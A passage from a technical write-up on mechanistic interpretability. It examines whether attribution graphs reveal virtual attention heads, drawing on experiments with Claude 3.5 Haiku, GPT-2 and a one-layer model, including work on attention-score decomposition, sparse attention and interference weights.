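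The chains in an edge are virtual heads in the strict sense, because the calculation blocks every route through an MLP layer. If an MLP layer transforms the information at token 2, the MLP layer's contribution appears as a separate path through a feature at that token, or ends in an error node, which has no inputs.

Computing an edge doesn't require listing the chains. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds similar graphs, computes all the edges into a node with a single backward pass. This makes the method practical, but it gives only the sum of the chains' contributions.

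For the same reason, a short path in a graph can hide a long chain of heads. In a graph for an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt's tokens to the answer is 2.3 edges long, but each edge can pass through several heads.

### Features at every layer

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried to determine which heads carry each edge and why those heads attend where they do. Transcoders alone were not enough, because the number of chains between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Cross-layer transcoders don't solve this problem.

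They solved this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, which placed features between the heads. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild its input as a sum of a few active features. They also considered learned replacements for the attention layers, and sparse autoencoders on each attention layer's output, but both built up larger errors across layers.

Each edge now joins features in adjacent layers, so it can't contain a chain of heads. Several heads in the same layer can still share it. The contribution of head h to an edge from feature s to feature t is

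a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ · W_OV,h · v_s) · A_h(t,s)

where a_s and a_t are the features' activations, v_s and v_t are their directions, and A_h(t,s) is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. The rest of the edge passes through the residual stream or the layer's MLP. The price is that effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, so an edge may describe only the immediate neighbourhood of one prompt.

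Placing features at every layer splits long chains of heads into single-head steps. Suppose a head in layer 3 copies information to a second token, and a head in layer 7 copies it on to a third. In a transcoder graph, this virtual head is one term inside one edge. In a graph with features at every layer, it is a path of five edges: one through the first head, three along the residual stream through layers 4 to 6, and one through the second head.

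To calculate the virtual head's share, one would have to follow the signal along this route, keep only the residual part of the three middle edges, and repeat this for every feature that could carry the information. Kamath and colleagues do not report such a calculation, and errors in the autoencoders would make it approximate.

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents another solution, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The team's graphs of Qwen3-1.7B have separate nodes for attention features and transcoder features, so information that moves twice could appear as two attention nodes in a row.

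### Tracing "Aunt Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from "Sally" features at the earlier "Sally" token to the answer, but this edge doesn't explain why the model attended to that token.

To explain where a head attends, Kamath and colleagues used the fact that an attention score is the product of a query and a key. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs, each with one feature at the receiving position and one at the source, plus bias and error terms. They applied this to the prompt as follows:

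1. They traced the edges into the "Sally" output and into features that promote saying "Sally". A small set of heads carried these edges from the earlier "Sally" to the second "Aunt".
2. They split those heads' attention scores into pairs of features. The heads seemed to combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle.
3. They selected the heads with large contributions, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in what these heads read as keys at "Sally". With these features removed, the model no longer repeated "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead.
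4. They traced how information about "Aunt" had reached the first "Sally". Most edges there led from an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and the same subset of heads carried nearly all the strong ones.

The two sets of heads are therefore connected through keys, as in other induction circuits, and do not form a virtual head.

### A possible chain in a multiple-choice question

Another of their examples may contain a virtual head. The prompt asks in what year the Second World War ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answers "B". Kamath and colleagues had suggested that a head first copies the letter "B" to the token "1945". A later head could then find the correct answer at "1945" and copy the letter from there to the end of the prompt. The two heads would form a virtual head if no MLP layer changed the letter's representation between the two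 copying steps.

The new graphs support part of this account. A fairly small set of heads carries the relevant edges, and these heads tend to attend to tokens with an active "correct answer" feature. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the feature at option B and adding it to the other options. These experiments concern where the heads attend and don't measure how much of the letter's influence passes through "1945".

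No published graph appears to show a chain of two or more heads carrying most of an edge, or to report what share of an edge a chain carries. The original graphs include virtual heads but don't measure them, and the later ones split them into steps without calculating the total for the whole chain.

### Parallel heads in GPT-2

The closest published measurement comes from GPT-2. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) assign the edges of transcoder graphs to heads without placing features in between. They score a head by computing an edge with and without that head blocked and taking the difference. The score covers every path through the head, including any chains of heads that the head belongs to.

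The sparse model is the ordinary model trained further to use as few attention connections as possible, where a connection is one head attending from one position to another. It keeps only 0.22% of the connections, and its loss is about 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the ordinary model.

In the graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" connect directly to the answer "small". In the sparse model, five heads account for 80% of the total score for these edges. All five read from the position of "large" and write to the last position, so they work in parallel and can't pass the information to one another. In the ordinary model, it takes more than forty heads to reach 80%, and Draye and colleagues do not say how much of that comes from chains.

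The sparse model may use fewer chains than an ordinary one, because its training penalised every connection. Moving information through an intermediate token takes at least two connections, while moving it directly takes one.

Scores of this kind could also measure the chains. Suppose an edge of 1.0 consists of 0.3 through head 1 alone, 0.3 through head 2 alone and 0.4 through both in sequence. Blocking either head alone removes 0.7, and blocking both removes 1.0. The two single-head scores add up to 1.4, which counts the chain twice, so the chain contributes 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4. In a deeper model, the same subtraction gives the total contribution of all paths through both heads, including those that also pass through other heads.

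The total for all chains would be even easier to obtain. One can directly calculate each single head's term in an edge, with at most 144 such terms in GPT-2. Subtracting these terms from the edge, along with the direct residual path if both features are at the same token, leaves the net contribution of virtual heads of every order. This avoids listing the exponentially many chains, which would be impractical. As in the image classifier, however, a small total could result from larger terms that cancel.

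### One attention behaviour spread over several heads

A pair of heads may be too small a unit of analysis. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for attention behaviours that several heads carry out together. They describe their results as preliminary.

Each of the 100,000 attention features trained on an 18-layer model moves information with its own weighted combination of the attention patterns of one layer's heads. When each feature could use only one head, the model needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. The single-head features also looked worse, more often attending between tokens that seemed unrelated.

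Jermyn and colleagues found signs that behaviours extend across layers too. They trained sparse autoencoders on the heads' value vectors in layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads. One autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones with the same error. This evidence is weaker because much of the same information remains in the residual stream between the two layers. A joint autoencoder could use fewer active features just by representing that information once, even if the heads in the two layers used it for different purposes.

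Later experiments also suggest this. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on many heads to stop the repetition of "Sally". When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that the other heads normally compensate. Goodfire, an interpretability company, instead splits a model's weights into simple parts. It reports that this method identifies attention algorithms in a 67-million-parameter language model even when they are spread over several heads.

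One two-step movement can be spread over many virtual heads, or pairs of heads. If four heads share the first step and four later heads share the second, there are 16 pairs, and each may carry only about 6% of the total. A search for the strongest pair could then miss an important chain.

The algebra extends easily to groups. If the first behaviour uses the combined pattern Σ c_h·A_h and the second uses Σ d_g·A_g, their product is

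ΣΣ d_g · c_h · (A_g·A_h)

This is a weighted sum over pairs of heads, and some of the weights can be negative. Jermyn and colleagues often found features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, so the combined pattern of a group doesn't have to be an attention pattern in the usual sense. Pairs remain convenient for calculation because the architecture defines them, but the model hasn't necessarily learned to move information in those units.

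### Interference in multiplied-out weights

Virtual heads are also hard to read from their weights because multiplying the matrices gives a weight between every possible input and output, including combinations the model never needs. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows that some of these weights are interference, meaning they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

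Their model has one layer with four heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, including those through the heads' OV matrices. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Training would not have made it large if each weight could be set independently, but the tokens have to share 256 dimensions.

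Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight affects the model's output and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes, so size was a poor guide to usefulness. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. The weights with the greatest effect were overwhelmingly helpful. In some cases the largest weights were also the useful ones, such as those of a feature that detects Chinese text and promotes Chinese characters.

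Reading a weight in isolation can also be misleading. One feature in the model responds to line breaks, although its largest positive direct weights come from token positions. Position also affects this feature through the attention heads, and the two inputs almost cancel. Either the direct weights or the OV products alone would therefore exaggerate the role of position.

The one-layer model contains no virtual heads, but products of OV matrices probably have the same problem. In a two-layer model with the same vocabulary, the product W_U·W_OV2·W_OV1·W_E would have about 16.8 million entries for each pair of heads. If the heads have 64 dimensions, about 520,000 numbers, or 3% as many, can specify the whole product, and both OV matrices are also used in other paths. Many of the entries are therefore likely to be by-products, and a large entry linking two tokens is not evidence that the model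 uses the virtual head to link them.

Data on how the model behaves can help to separate the two. For a weight w that leads through a head to a next token with probability p, Turner and colleagues estimate the effect on the output as the average of

½ · w² · s² · p · (1 − p)

where s is the head's attention to the source token. For a virtual head, s would be the share in the combined pattern A2·A1. Suppose that s is 0.5 for two weights whose source tokens are equally common. A weight of 6 towards a next token with probability 0.0001 scores about 0.00045 nats. A weight of 1 towards a token with probability 0.3 scores about 0.026 nats, nearly 60 times as much.

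Attribution graphs avoid part of the problem by using only features that are active on the prompt, which removes many misleading connections. Ameisen and colleagues found that, even among the largest positive weights between features in the 18-layer model, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. But an active edge can still push the model towards a wrong answer, and changing the source feature does little to test the edge itself, because with the attention patterns frozen, the target's response follows almost automatically from the weights.
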